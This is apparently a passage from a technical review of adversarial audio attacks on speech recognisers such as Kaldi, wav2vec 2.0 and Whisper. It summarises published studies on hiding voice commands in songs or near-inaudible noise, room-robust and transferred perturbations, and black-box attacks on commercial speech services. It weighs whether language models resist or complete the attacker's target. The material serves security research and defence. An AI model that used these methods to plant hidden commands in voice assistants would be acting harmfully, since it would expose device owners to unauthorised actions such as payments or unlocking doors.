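DeepSpeech and the TED-talk recogniser can run without an external language model. In Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit developed at Johns Hopkins University, the language model is part of the structure that the decoder searches. The researchers who attacked Kaldi judged success by the complete decoder's output, so a language model was certainly running.

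### A graph of sounds, words and sentences

Kaldi is a hybrid system: a neural network scores the sound, and a separate search finds the words. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, divide the process into three stages:

1. Kaldi cuts the recording into overlapping frames and calculates how much energy each frequency has in each frame.
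2. The network gives every state a probability in every frame. A state is part of a speech sound, such as the beginning of the "l" in "light". The same sound can have different states next to different neighbours, because people pronounce it differently there.
3. The search finds the best path through a graph and outputs the words along it.

Kaldi builds the graph in advance from four smaller ones. The first represents the order of the states within each sound, the second the influence of neighbouring sounds, and the third the pronunciation of every word in the dictionary. The fourth contains the language model, or grammar, which scores sequences of words.

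Suppose someone says "turn the light off". After "the", the graph branches to the words in the dictionary. The branch for "light" leads through the states of its three sounds in order, and a state can repeat for several frames if the speaker is slow. The branch for "right" begins with other states. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a path is

Σ (over frames t) log p_t(state at t) + a · log P_LM(words)

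Kaldi can output only words in its dictionary, because its decoding graph has no path that spells a non-word such as "lighd". This is a stronger constraint than in a recogniser that assembles words from characters. As with any lexicon, errors made of real words, such as "right" or "unlock the front door", remain possible.

Kaldi's search also scores each path separately, whereas CTC beam search adds up all the paths for one text. If an attack makes the desired state the most probable one in every frame, the desired path has the highest acoustic score, and only the other terms in the total score can make another path win. In CTC beam search, the combined probability of rival paths can also outweigh the desired text, which can defeat the greedy-only examples that Carlini and Wagner made for DeepSpeech.

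An invented example shows how large the acoustic lead has to be. Suppose the language model gives the speaker's sentence a natural-log probability 20 higher than the attacker's, which makes it nearly 500 million times as probable. A language-model weight of 16 multiplies this difference to 320. Five seconds of audio contain about 500 frames at one frame every 10 milliseconds, so the attacker needs an average acoustic lead of 0.64 per frame. This means the attacker's state has to be only about 1.9 times as probable as the speaker's. The lead per frame can be this small because it accumulates over every frame, while the language model contributes only one score per word.

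### Commands hidden in songs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, used white-box access to a ready-made Kaldi model to alter songs so that Kaldi would transcribe them as voice commands. For each command, they obtained a spoken version that Kaldi already transcribed correctly and recorded the sequence of states the decoder passed through. They then changed the song until the network's most probable states matched that sequence.

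CommanderSong (2018) combined 12 commands with 26 songs to produce more than 200 altered recordings. Given the files directly, Kaldi recognised every word of every command, including "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment". The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for each command was between 14 and 18.6 dB. About 200 people listened to the songs, and none of them could make out a word of the commands.

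The researchers also played two of the commands through three loudspeakers and recorded them with a phone 1.5 metres away. Kaldi recognised between 60% and 96% of the command words. These perturbations were much louder, with an SNR below 2 dB.

None of the altered songs that Yuan and colleagues tried on DeepSpeech produced the right command. They then altered ten of the songs further with Carlini and Wagner's attack until DeepSpeech also transcribed the command, and Kaldi still recognised it. One recording can therefore fool two recognisers with very different decoders if the attacker prepares it for both.

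### Perturbations near the threshold of hearing

Schönherr and colleagues wanted a perturbation that people would hardly notice, so they limited the changes at each moment and frequency using the model of hearing that lets MP3 compression discard masked sounds.

The attacker chooses a sentence, and a procedure called forced alignment assigns the sentence's states to the frames of the original recording. Many assignments are possible because the sentence can start at different times and run at different speeds, so the procedure searches for the one that best fits the existing sound. The attack then alters the audio to bring the network's output closer to those states, using a loss that compares the two and contains no language-model score.

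The recogniser used Kaldi's standard recipe for *Wall Street Journal* readings, with more than 80 hours of training speech and a dictionary of over 100,000 words. The first tests ran the attack for 500 steps on 70 recordings from ten speakers. The word error rate (WER) here is measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low value means the attack succeeded. The last column gives the researchers' measure of how far the perturbation exceeds the hearing thresholds.

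| Version of the attack | WER against the target (%) | Audible excess (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing limit, states spread evenly | 1.43 | 11.62 |
| Hearing limit, states spread evenly | 64.29 | 7.04 |
| Hearing limit, forced alignment | 36.43 | 5.49 |

Without the hearing limit, the language model gave almost no protection. Kaldi got only about one in 70 words of the attacker's sentence wrong. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured a WER of 5.9% on ordinary speech with an unmodified Kaldi system trained with the same recipe. Kaldi thus produced the attacker's sentence more accurately than it transcribes ordinary speech, although these tests apparently used a single target sentence for all the recordings.

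The other two rows differ only in how the attack spread the sentence over the recording. Forced alignment lowered the WER by almost 28 points and also made the perturbation less audible. The words were the same in both cases, so their language-model score was too. An attacker can therefore improve an attack considerably by choosing a better path for the same text.

The remaining errors at 36.43% may have occurred because the network failed to favour the desired states within the hearing limit, or because it favoured them by too little to outweigh the language model. The published results do not distinguish between these causes. Comparing the network's most probable states with the desired ones in the failed recordings would show how often the search discarded desired states that the network had ranked highest.

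The attacker could adjust how far the perturbation was allowed to exceed the hearing thresholds. After 1,000 steps, the WER was 5.0% with an allowance of 40 dB, 77% with 10 dB and 129% with none. The rate can exceed 100% when the recogniser still transcribes the original speech rather than the attacker's text.

The paper's claim of success in up to 98% of cases comes from a separate test. The researchers made 100 random pairs of recordings and target texts, ran the full decoder after every 100 steps, and stopped when its output matched the target exactly or after 5,000 steps. Two of the 100 attempts failed with speech and a 40 dB allowance, and nine failed with music and no allowance. These figures apply to targets of moderate length, since the researchers replaced any pair that would have required more than six speech sounds per second.

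Eisenhofer and colleagues later ran the attack on another 50 recordings, with "send secret financial report" as the target. They counted the best of four runs for each recording. All 50 attacks succeeded without the hearing limit, and 37 succeeded with it.

The language model failed to block even target sentences that would be unusual in a financial newspaper. The listening test included "the cake is a lie" and "welcome to the jungle zombie coming winter is coming", and it used only adversarial recordings that Kaldi had transcribed as the complete target. An attack can therefore succeed with an unlikely sentence if its words are in the dictionary and its acoustic lead is large enough.

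In that test, 22 people with good but non-native English typed out what they heard. Their WER against the original speech was 12.59% for unaltered recordings and 12.61% for adversarial ones, and none understood a hidden sentence. Another 30 people compared the sound quality of altered and unaltered recordings, and the researchers excluded three for unreliable ratings. The rest usually rated the original higher, so the changes were often audible in a direct comparison. Among the altered recordings, they preferred those made with a hearing limit.

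### Playing the attack in a room

Echoes in a room can destroy a perturbation computed for a clean audio file. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020; first version 2019) therefore computed perturbations intended to work across many simulated rooms. Each simulation had its own room dimensions, echo time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. The attack stopped early if the full decoder produced the target transcription after the audio had passed through a separate test simulation.

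The researchers then played the resulting audio in a real room with adjustable acoustics, placing the loudspeaker and microphone about three metres apart. They made 20 examples for each version of the attack, discarded those with too much clipping, and played the rest five times each. The table compares attacks that simulated a short stretch of echo (512 audio samples) with attacks that simulated a long one (8,192).

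| Time for echoes to fade (s) | WER, short simulation (%) | Exact targets | WER, long simulation (%) | Exact targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 42.2 | 5 of 20 | 33.3 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 | 68.9 | 1 of 20 | 42.0 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 | 91.6 | 0 of 20 | 68.7 | 2 of 20 |

The longer simulation lowered the WER in every case but required a louder perturbation, with an average segmental SNR of 3.2 dB compared with 7.6 dB for the shorter one. Adding the hearing limit made both versions much less reliable. At an echo time of 0.42 seconds, the WER rose to about 70% for both, and only the longer simulation produced exact targets, two out of 20.

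Tailoring the attack to the test room did not help the attacker. With speech recordings and the short simulation, the tailored attack had a WER of 65.0%, compared with 42.2% for the general one. The general attack also worked in three other rooms, where its WER was between 40% and 74% and one or two of the 20 examples gave the exact sentence. One example succeeded with the loudspeaker outside an office and the door open.

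These success rates are low, but an attacker who can prepare many recordings needs only one that works. The rates also don't measure how much protection the language model provides. Echoes can reduce the attacker's acoustic lead, and the language model may then determine some of the words. But the researchers did not decode the recordings with a weaker language model, so the echoes alone might account for the failures.

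### Three ways to take the language model into account

The experiments on Kaldi tested the language model more severely than most of those on DeepSpeech, but they were not fully adaptive attacks. An attacker can take the language model into account to different degrees:

- **Testing with the full decoder.** The attacker computes a perturbation on the acoustic model and then checks whether the complete recogniser writes the target. This gives an honest success rate, but does nothing by itself to help the attack.
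- **Choosing a path that the decoder accepts.** The attacker starts from states that spell out dictionary words in a permitted order. The network's most probable states then form a complete path through the graph, though another path may still have a higher total score.
- **Optimising the language-model score as well.** The attacker compares the total score of the target with the scores of its rivals, including the language-model terms, and changes the audio until the target wins.

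The Kaldi papers compare as follows:

| Attack | Tested with the full decoder | Chose an accepted path | Optimised the language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from speech that Kaldi had transcribed correctly | No |
| Schönherr and colleagues (2018) | Yes, also during one test | Yes, from the target text | No |
| Schönherr and colleagues (*IMPERIO*) | Yes, also to decide when to stop | Yes, from the target text | No |

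Choosing an accepted path ensures that the target fits the dictionary, but it doesn't make the sentence more probable under the language model. Forced alignment is given the target text and only has to place it in time, so no other sentence competes with it. During decoding, the language model still assigns the speaker's words a higher probability than the target. The attacks overcame this full difference by raising the target's acoustic score far enough above that of the speaker's words.

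An attack that included the language-model score could probably be quieter. The attacker could use less of the perturbation on words that the language model scores as likely and more on the improbable ones. A likely target sentence may even get a higher language-model score than the speaker's sentence, which matters in the later experiments on wav2vec 2.0. The loudness of the published Kaldi attacks is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs against this decoder.

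### Attackers who see only the transcript

An attacker with black-box access receives transcripts from the complete recogniser, so they already reflect the dictionary, the language model, its weight and any pruning. If the attacker keeps only the changes that improve the final result, the attack adapts to all of these, even if the attacker does not know there is a language model.

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) attacked Kaldi in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*. Their program made many random variations of a recording and favoured those that sounded similar to the original but changed the transcript most. On 100 Common Voice recordings, untargeted attacks using the more effective of two search methods raised the mean error from 1.0 to 4.68. The paper calls these values word error rates, but they appear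 to be counts of wrong words per recording, because it describes other results as a number of words away from the target.

Recordings altered to fool DeepSpeech raised the mean error on Kaldi only to 1.9. Optimising on Kaldi's own transcripts therefore made a large difference. Kaldi's acoustic network also differs from DeepSpeech's, so the difference does not measure adaptation to the language model alone.

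The targeted attacks worked less well. The paper gives the mean error against the target on Kaldi as 3.33 in its table but 1.83 in its text. By either figure, Kaldi's output was further from the target than DeepSpeech's. Kaldi's decoder may have made the attack harder, but so may its acoustic network, and the program ran for at most 50 rounds.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) were much more successful in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. They attacked speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek using only the final transcripts. Their attack, Occam, starts with synthetic speech that the service already transcribes as the target command. It then brings the audio closer to a harmless recording, keeping a change only if the transcript still matches the command exactly.

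Occam succeeded with all ten commands on each of the five services, using 30,000 queries per attack, or 10,000 on Google. This success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the synthetic speech succeeds before the attack changes it. Five other methods that used only final transcripts also succeeded with all ten commands. Loudness is a more informative measure. Occam's perturbations were quieter relative to the original recording, with an average SNR of 14.37 dB, compared with 6.2 to 8.5 dB for the other five. At 14.37 dB, the recording has about 27 times the energy of the perturbation.

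Zheng and colleagues describe a language model as a standard part of a speech recogniser, and the services probably used one. The companies do not disclose their designs, so the experiment cannot show how strong the language models were, but the attackers succeeded without knowing this.

In practice, an attacker can make only a limited number of queries, because a service could notice or block thousands of similar recordings. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) trained a network to predict promising changes to the audio and reported competitive results with significantly fewer queries.

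Some attacks described as black-box require more than the transcript. As Khare and colleagues point out, the attack on DeepSpeech in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) uses the acoustic network's output scores. The network produces these scores before the decoder applies any language model, so an attack that relies on them does not automatically adapt to the language model.

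### Why a search that blocks gradients is not enough

Kaldi's decoder selects one best path. As the audio changes gradually, the transcript usually stays the same until a word suddenly changes. The transcript therefore provides no gradient, so the usual way of calculating an attack does not work through the whole recogniser, and the search could appear to protect it.

The attacks did not need to calculate gradients through the decoder's choice of the best path. Yuan's and Schönherr's groups fixed the desired path in advance and calculated gradients only as far as the network's output. Occam and the attack by Khare's group did not use gradients. An attacker could also replace the choice of the best path with a sum over all paths, which changes smoothly with the audio and can include the language-model scores.

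Eisenhofer and colleagues warn defenders not to rely on keeping the model secret either, because an attacker can still transfer an attack to the hidden recogniser from an imitation of it.

Blocking gradients makes an attack harder to compute, but the perturbation needed may be just as quiet as before. The language model adds protection only as far as it forces the attacker to change the audio more. To measure this, researchers would have to attack the same Kaldi system at several language-model weights and compare the quietest perturbations that succeed. They would have to compute each attack for the weight being tested, since one computed for a different weight might fail where an adapted one would succeed. Neither paper from Schönherr's group includes this comparison.

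## wav2vec 2.0, 2022: a language model that completes the attacker's sentence

The language model hindered the attacks on Kaldi because it usually gave the target sentence a lower prior probability than the speaker's own words. Olivier and colleagues found that a language model can also help the attacker. They computed perturbations on some networks, used them against others, and decoded the results with and without an n-gram model. Decoding with the n-gram model brought the transcripts closer to the attacker's sentences.

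### Targeted attacks that transfer

Olivier and Raj found that wav2vec 2.0 was an exception to researchers' long-held belief that a targeted attack needed white-box access. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), they recall that a perturbation computed on one copy of DeepSpeech 2 failed on another copy that differed only in its random training seed.

In the first stage of training, self-supervised pretraining, the network learns to match two internal representations of the same sound, using untranscribed recordings. Developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. Pretraining is expensive, so many recognisers start from the same few pretrained networks, which anyone can download.

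A transferred attack often produces only part of its target, so both studies need a measure that gives credit for individual words. Olivier and colleagues define targeted success as

targeted success = max(0, 1 − WER against the target)

Suppose the target is "we must leave the house tonight" and the recogniser outputs "we must leave the hows tonight". One of six words is wrong, so the attack's success is 83%. A transcript that has nothing in common with the target scores zero, even if its word error rate (WER) is above 100%.

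Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings and gave the altered audio to other recognisers. The third column below gives targeted success, converted from their error rates. The last column gives the WER against the spoken words after an untargeted attack at 25 dB. LSTMs and transformers are types of neural network, and the hours refer to transcribed speech.

| Perturbation computed on | Used against | Targeted success (%) | WER, untargeted attack (%) |
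|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC | LSTM with attention decoder, same encoder | 14 | 121 |
| Transformer with CTC | LSTM with attention decoder | 4 | 14 |
| LSTM with CTC | Transformer with attention decoder | 0 | 34 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 52 | 80 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 39 | 84 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 9 | 46 |
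| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37 | 37 |

The models in the first three pairs learned only from transcribed speech, and almost none of the attacker's target sentence appeared in the output. The two base versions of wav2vec 2.0 share a pretrained network, which could explain their high figures. But perturbations computed on the large version, which has a different architecture and started from different weights, still achieved 37% success on a base version. Pretraining therefore seems to make networks vulnerable in similar ways, although perturbations computed on the base version achieved only 9% success on the large one.

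Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance with their untargeted attack. Perturbations from a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER to 9–19%, whereas those from a generator trained on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to only 4–12%. They suggest that wav2vec 2.0 learns features that are easier to separate, so the directions in which those features fail transfer more readily to other networks.

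Olivier and Raj used no external language model, so the attacker's words can reach a second recogniser through the acoustic networks alone.

### The experiment with 85 recordings

Olivier and colleagues scaled this up, using two networks to alter 85 LibriSpeech clips and testing the altered clips on many other recognisers. They chose their targets from a list of 13 audiobook sentences. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was about 30 dB, so the speech had about a thousand times the energy of the perturbation.

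The altered clips partly fooled most of the publicly released recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a workshop version of the paper, reports a highest targeted success rate of 80%. It also describes self-supervised learning as "a major cause" of the transfer, slightly more cautious than the original paper's claim that it is the main cause.

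A success of 80% means about one word error for every five words of the target, not that four out of five transcripts matched it completely. If word errors were independent, a six-word sentence would be fully correct only about a quarter of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more sentences intact, but the share of perfect transcripts is probably still well below 80%.

### Decoding with and without the n-gram model

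The main results include an n-gram model for every recogniser that had one available, so in an appendix Olivier and colleagues decoded the attacked clips again without it to compare scores. The n-gram model increased the success of targeted attacks on every recogniser they compared.

The reported increase of 8 to 17% is in percentage points. The smallest difference between the two scores is 7.8 points and the largest is 17.0. A relative gain of 17% would raise a success rate of 50% only to 58.5%, whereas a gain of 17 points raises it to 67%. The n-gram model removed roughly 8 to 17 word errors for every 100 words of the target.

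For a recogniser that reached 80% success with the n-gram model, gains of this size would imply 63% to 72% without it. At 63%, the n-gram model would have corrected almost half of the mistakes the perturbation had left in the attacker's sentence. The difference would be greater for complete sentences. Again assuming independent errors, a 63% success rate gives a perfect six-word target only about 6% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time at 80%.

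Olivier and colleagues conclude that language models are "more of a liability than a defense", and the evidence supports this for their attack. This does not mean that an operator should switch the language model off. On the most vulnerable recognisers, most of the attacker's words came through even without it, and every user would lose the accuracy it adds on ordinary speech.

If n-gram models were more often available for self-supervised recognisers than for the others, some of the gap between the two groups in the main results comes from decoding. Decoding can hardly explain the whole gap, because Olivier and Raj found a large one without any language model.

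### How the prior corrects the target

An attacker tunes a perturbation to a particular network. It usually has a weaker effect on another network, so some characters of the target sentence come out wrong. The output then looks like a transcript of someone saying the attacker's sentence slightly unclearly, and an n-gram model corrects the errors as it would correct "bostin" to "boston".

An invented example shows why the language model does not restore the speaker's words. The speaker says "she put the letter on the table", and the attacker's target is again "we must leave the house tonight". The language-model weight is 0.5 and there is no word bonus.

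| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language-model score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we must leave the hows tonight" | −6 | −34 | −23 |
| "we must leave the house tonight" (target) | −8 | −22 | −19 |
| "she put the letter on the table" (spoken) | −45 | −20 | −55 |

Greedy decoding would probably return something like the first line. The n-gram model scores the target 12 higher than the misspelled version, which becomes 6 after weighting and exceeds the acoustic margin of 2. It scores the spoken sentence 2 higher than the target, but this becomes only 1 after weighting, against an acoustic margin of 37 in the target's favour. The spoken sentence would win only with a weight above 18.5.

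A language model normally uses the surrounding words to decide how to repair a misspelling. After a largely successful attack, those words are the attacker's, so correcting genuine misspellings helps complete the attacker's sentence. This differs from the earlier example, where a prior introduced an error by replacing the correct word "stoop" with the more common "stop".

By the same reasoning, the n-gram model may instead remove the attacker's words if a perturbation transfers so badly that only one or two words of the target appear among the speaker's own, because the surrounding words then make the speaker's sentence more likely. A transcript that mixes the two sentences more evenly gives the model little useful context in either direction.

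Anyone could check this with Olivier's public dataset, *librispeech_asr_adversarial*, which provides the 85 clips in four versions, one unaltered and three attacked. They could sort the attacked clips by targeted success without a language model, then see whether the n-gram model helps the attacker on the clips where the attack transferred well and the speaker on the others. The average gains of 7.8 to 17.0 points could hide such a difference.

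### Attacks that only need to cause errors

The appendix reports only targeted success, so it does not show whether the n-gram model recovered any of the speaker's words. The model had little room to do so, because untargeted success was already 100% on many recognisers, and those results also include an n-gram model where one was available.

An untargeted attack has no target sentence for a language model to complete. The language model can still do harm for a different reason, as in the camouflage experiment, where it split non-words into real words. Calling it a "liability" therefore describes a particular risk in targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, the evidence is closer to showing that it offers no protection.

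Recent work on transferred attacks is mostly of the second kind. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested a practice that Olivier and Raj had warned about four years earlier, in which an organisation fine-tunes a public network and keeps the result private. The attacker computes a perturbation on the public network without ever querying the private one. Across four networks and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), these perturbations raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, with an SNR of at least 27 dB. The attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

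Two of the four networks were versions of Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech. Untargeted errors can therefore carry over without self-supervised pretraining if the private recogniser is derived from the public one. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also qualifies the finding by Xie and colleagues that perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT hardly affect Whisper. Its attack changes features from a self-supervised network and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech. The altered speech caused errors in versions of Whisper smaller and larger than the one used to compute it, and in recognisers outside the Whisper family. In one configuration the recogniser's WER was 75.43%, while human transcribers' was 5.47%.

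With this many errors, an n-gram model has little correct context to use, but adding one might help once another defence has reduced the errors. Nafez and colleagues lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8% by fine-tuning the networks on recordings attacked in several ways.

### Targets that are unlikely as English

Both the speech and the 13 target sentences came from audiobooks, so an n-gram model suited to LibriSpeech would have rated the targets and the correct transcripts equally likely. The same model might have hindered the attacker if the targets had been odd or ungrammatical.

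The answer probably depends on the type of mistake. If the target is "tonight house the leave must we" and the perturbation produces "hows" for "house", the n-gram model can still correct the error, because even a model that ignored context would give "house" a much higher probability. But the neighbouring words no longer favour "house" over "how" or "horse", and the model may replace correctly transferred words with ones that fit better. Scrambled targets should therefore reduce the gain of 8 to 17 points and might turn it into a loss.

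No published experiment seems to have made this comparison. It would require generating new perturbations for the same 85 clips, with the same 13 sentences as targets in both original and scrambled word order, and decoding each set with and without the n-gram model. Since the words and target lengths would be the same, any difference in the model's effect would come from word order.

The nearest available evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared several target texts on a recogniser with an attention decoder. They placed a four-second sound before each recording and trained it to make the recogniser write one fixed text whatever the person said. The table gives success rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets, counting only exact matches. Distortion, measured on the easier set, is the peak of the added sound relative to that of the speech, so a value closer to zero means a louder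 sound.

| Target | Distortion (dB) | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | −23.6 | 99.8 and 100 |
| "thank you" | −23.5 | 99.9 and 99.9 |
| "carpe diem" | −11.3 | 95.7 and 92.0 |
| "to be or not to be" | −18.1 | 66.9 and 71.8 |

"Thank you" and "carpe diem" both have two words, but "carpe diem" needed a sound with a peak about four times as high and still succeeded slightly less often. This fits the idea that an unlikely target is harder for an attacker to produce, because an attention decoder has an internal language model. The difference may also have an acoustic cause, namely how rare those sounds were in the network's training data.

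Length had a much larger effect. Even the familiar phrase "to be or not to be" succeeded only about 70% of the time, and adding "that is the question" reduced the success rate to about 2%. The attack was also very different from a perturbation made for a single recording, and against a CTC recogniser it almost never produced "thank you", so these figures cannot be applied to wav2vec 2.0.

Even if a language model did resist ungrammatical targets, this would hinder few attackers, because they usually want grammatical text that a person or a program will act on. Names are an exception, since a payment instruction needs the right payee and an n-gram model may well change a rare surname.

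### A language model for a narrow domain

A clinic could use a language model trained only on medical dictation. The model would assign a low prior probability to sentences from outside that domain, even fluent ones, which would make it harder for an attacker to get the system to transcribe them.

How much this helps depends on the size of the acoustic lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model scores the dictated phrase "no sign of fracture" at −8 and the target "open the front door" at −40. With a weight of 0.5, the attacker has to make up 16 points in the acoustic score. Over two seconds of audio at 50 frames per second, that averages 0.16 per frame, so the attacker's symbols have to be about 17% more probable than the speaker's. An attacker with white-box access can achieve this easily. A transferred attack is less certain to succeed, because the attacker cannot measure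 the lead on the hidden recogniser, and a perturbation that falls slightly short fails.

A strict word list goes further, because the recogniser cannot write "open the front door" at all if "door" is not on the list. It still has to write something, which may not be what the speaker said. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) give an example of this forced matching with a much larger vocabulary in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*. They said the meaningless words "voo terg spron" to the assistant three times, and it transcribed them as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom".

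Researchers could run a first test of a narrow prior without computing new attacks, by decoding the public clips with n-gram models trained on medical, legal or financial text and measuring targeted success for each. But the speech comes from audiobooks, so these models would also assign low probability to what the speaker actually said. A fair test for clinical use would need medical dictation, with attack targets from outside medicine.

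*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), a survey, found only a few studies of attacks on the language model or the later processing of the text. It suggests that the usual gradient methods are hard to apply to these stages.

### Short commands that the domain makes likely

An attacker who knows the domain can choose a target phrase that the language model expects. For example, if a home assistant's language model expects one of 200 equally likely commands, each has a log probability of about −5.3. The model might score a sentence from a conversation in the room at −60. With a language-model weight of 0.5, any command then has an advantage of about 27 over that sentence, so the attacker's "open the door" wins even if the acoustic model scores the spoken sentence 20 higher. If the person speaking is also giving one of the 200 commands,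 the language model scores both commands equally.

Bispham and colleagues described this danger four years before Olivier and colleagues measured a version of it. They reasoned that once a recogniser has mistaken one sound for a word of a command, the language model makes the following words of that command more probable. To test whether people could hide commands in nonsense, they replaced the first consonants of five short commands so that each one rhymed with the original but contained no English words. They synthesised the phrases and gave them to Google Assistant as audio files.

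The assistant transcribed "hurn glight squoo", a nonsense version of "turn light blue", as "turn the lights blue". It added a "the" that was in neither the sound nor the researchers' command, as one would expect from a prior that favours natural English. The experiment had no version with the language model switched off, so the language model's role is an inference. The attack was unreliable. About 2,000 attempts produced 15 successes, and in tests through a loudspeaker 4 of 225 phrases worked, but not consistently when played again. The researchers made the nonsense phrases by random variation, without the optimisation used to compute a perturbation.

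More recent attackers also choose short commands. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) used targets such as "open the door", "call my wife" and "turn off the light" for transferred attacks, including some on Whisper. A prior weighted towards commands would favour all of these. Short targets are also easier to attack with because the perturbation has to produce fewer words. A test of the prior would therefore have to compare these commands with equally short phrases that nobody says to an assistant.

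Sometimes the attacker does not need the correction. Google Assistant transcribed one of the nonsense phrases as "turns off the light" and still switched the device off.

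## Whisper, speech language models and transcript correction, 2022–2026

Olivier and colleagues could measure the n-gram model's effect on wav2vec 2.0 because they could switch that model off. Many newer recognisers have no separate language model to switch off, because the same parameters process the sound and encode the language prior. Other systems send finished transcripts to a separate large language model for correction, usually without the audio.

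### A decoder with its own prior

Like the recogniser for TED talks, Whisper has an encoder and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time. The score of a text is

log P(y|x) = Σ (over tokens i) log P(token i | earlier tokens, x)

The decoder gives "light" a high probability after "turn the" partly because of the sound and partly because of those two words. Unlike the formula for shallow fusion, this one has no weight a that an engineer could adjust to change the balance between the two influences.

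Engineers can still estimate the decoder's internal language model and remove some of its influence. Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, a survey, describe a method that calculates the internal score from the recogniser's own parameters and subtracts it during the search:

log P(y|x) − s · log P_internal LM(y) + a · log P_LM(y)

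Here s sets how much to subtract. The subtraction is usually meant to give more influence to an external language model suited to a new subject. It can make ordinary transcription worse if the internal model was already good.

### Attacks with Whisper's own gradients

Perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 hardly affected Whisper. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, used Whisper's own gradients and degraded its transcripts far more. For the untargeted attack, they ran 200 gradient steps on each of 75 LibriSpeech recordings and kept Whisper's default beam search, with a beam width of five. For comparison, they attacked a SpeechBrain transformer that also has a decoder but was trained only on LibriSpeech.

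| Model | Parameters (millions) | WER, clean (%) | WER, white noise at 0 dB (%) | WER, attack at 40 dB (%) | WER, attack at 35 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper small, English only | 244 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

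The perturbation at 40 dB has one ten-thousandth the energy of the white noise at 0 dB, yet it caused slightly more errors in the large model.

The small Whisper model made far fewer errors than the SpeechBrain transformer under white noise but about as many under attack. Whisper's decoders were trained on far more text than a decoder trained on LibriSpeech, but the extra text did not noticeably protect the small model against attack. The larger Whisper models were more robust, but their encoders are also larger, so the improvement may not come from the decoder.

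For the targeted attack, Olivier and Raj used 17 recordings and a single target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com". An attack counted as successful only if Whisper's transcript matched the target exactly. They report success on 50% to 90% of sentences, but the rates in their table range from 52.9% to 100%. Each recording accounts for almost six percentage points. The attack worked more often on English-only models than on multilingual ones. Across the four model sizes that exist in both versions, it succeeded 60 out of 68 times on the English-only models and 47 out of 68 on the multilingual ones.

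The perturbations were mostly very quiet, with average SNRs above 35 dB for six of the nine models. Attacks on the large model needed louder perturbations, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB. The paper states that an attack had to exceed 30 dB to count as a success, but some successes in the table must have missed that threshold, because the averages for the medium and large multilingual models are below 30 dB. Applying the rule would lower those models' success rates of 64.7% and 82.4%.

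Carlini and Wagner's original attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was particularly hard to change. Olivier and Raj solved this by counting the first token twice in the loss, but they do not explain the difficulty. The first token may be harder to change because there are no earlier target words to make it more likely. Once the decoder has written "OK", its prior makes "Google" more likely. If so, the learned prior hinders the attack at the start of the sentence and helps it afterwards, much as the n-gram model helped to complete targets on wav2vec 2.0.

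Multilingual Whisper models can also be attacked through language identification. Before transcribing, the model identifies the language and places a token for it at the start of the decoder's text, where it influences everything that follows. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 gradient steps, at an SNR of 45 dB, to make the medium model choose the wrong language. The word error rate (WER) rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the correct language and the wrongly chosen one. For English and Italian, which had much more training data, the attack raised WER by between 16 and 60 percentage points. Such an attack changes a single token to replace the decoder's prior with one for another language, so it does not have to outweigh the original prior.

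They also tried a defence that adds random noise to the recording before Whisper processes it. At the lower of two noise levels, this cut the base model's WER under the 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. The defence presumably works because the noise masks part of the perturbation and Whisper copes well with noise.

### Decoders compared with CTC

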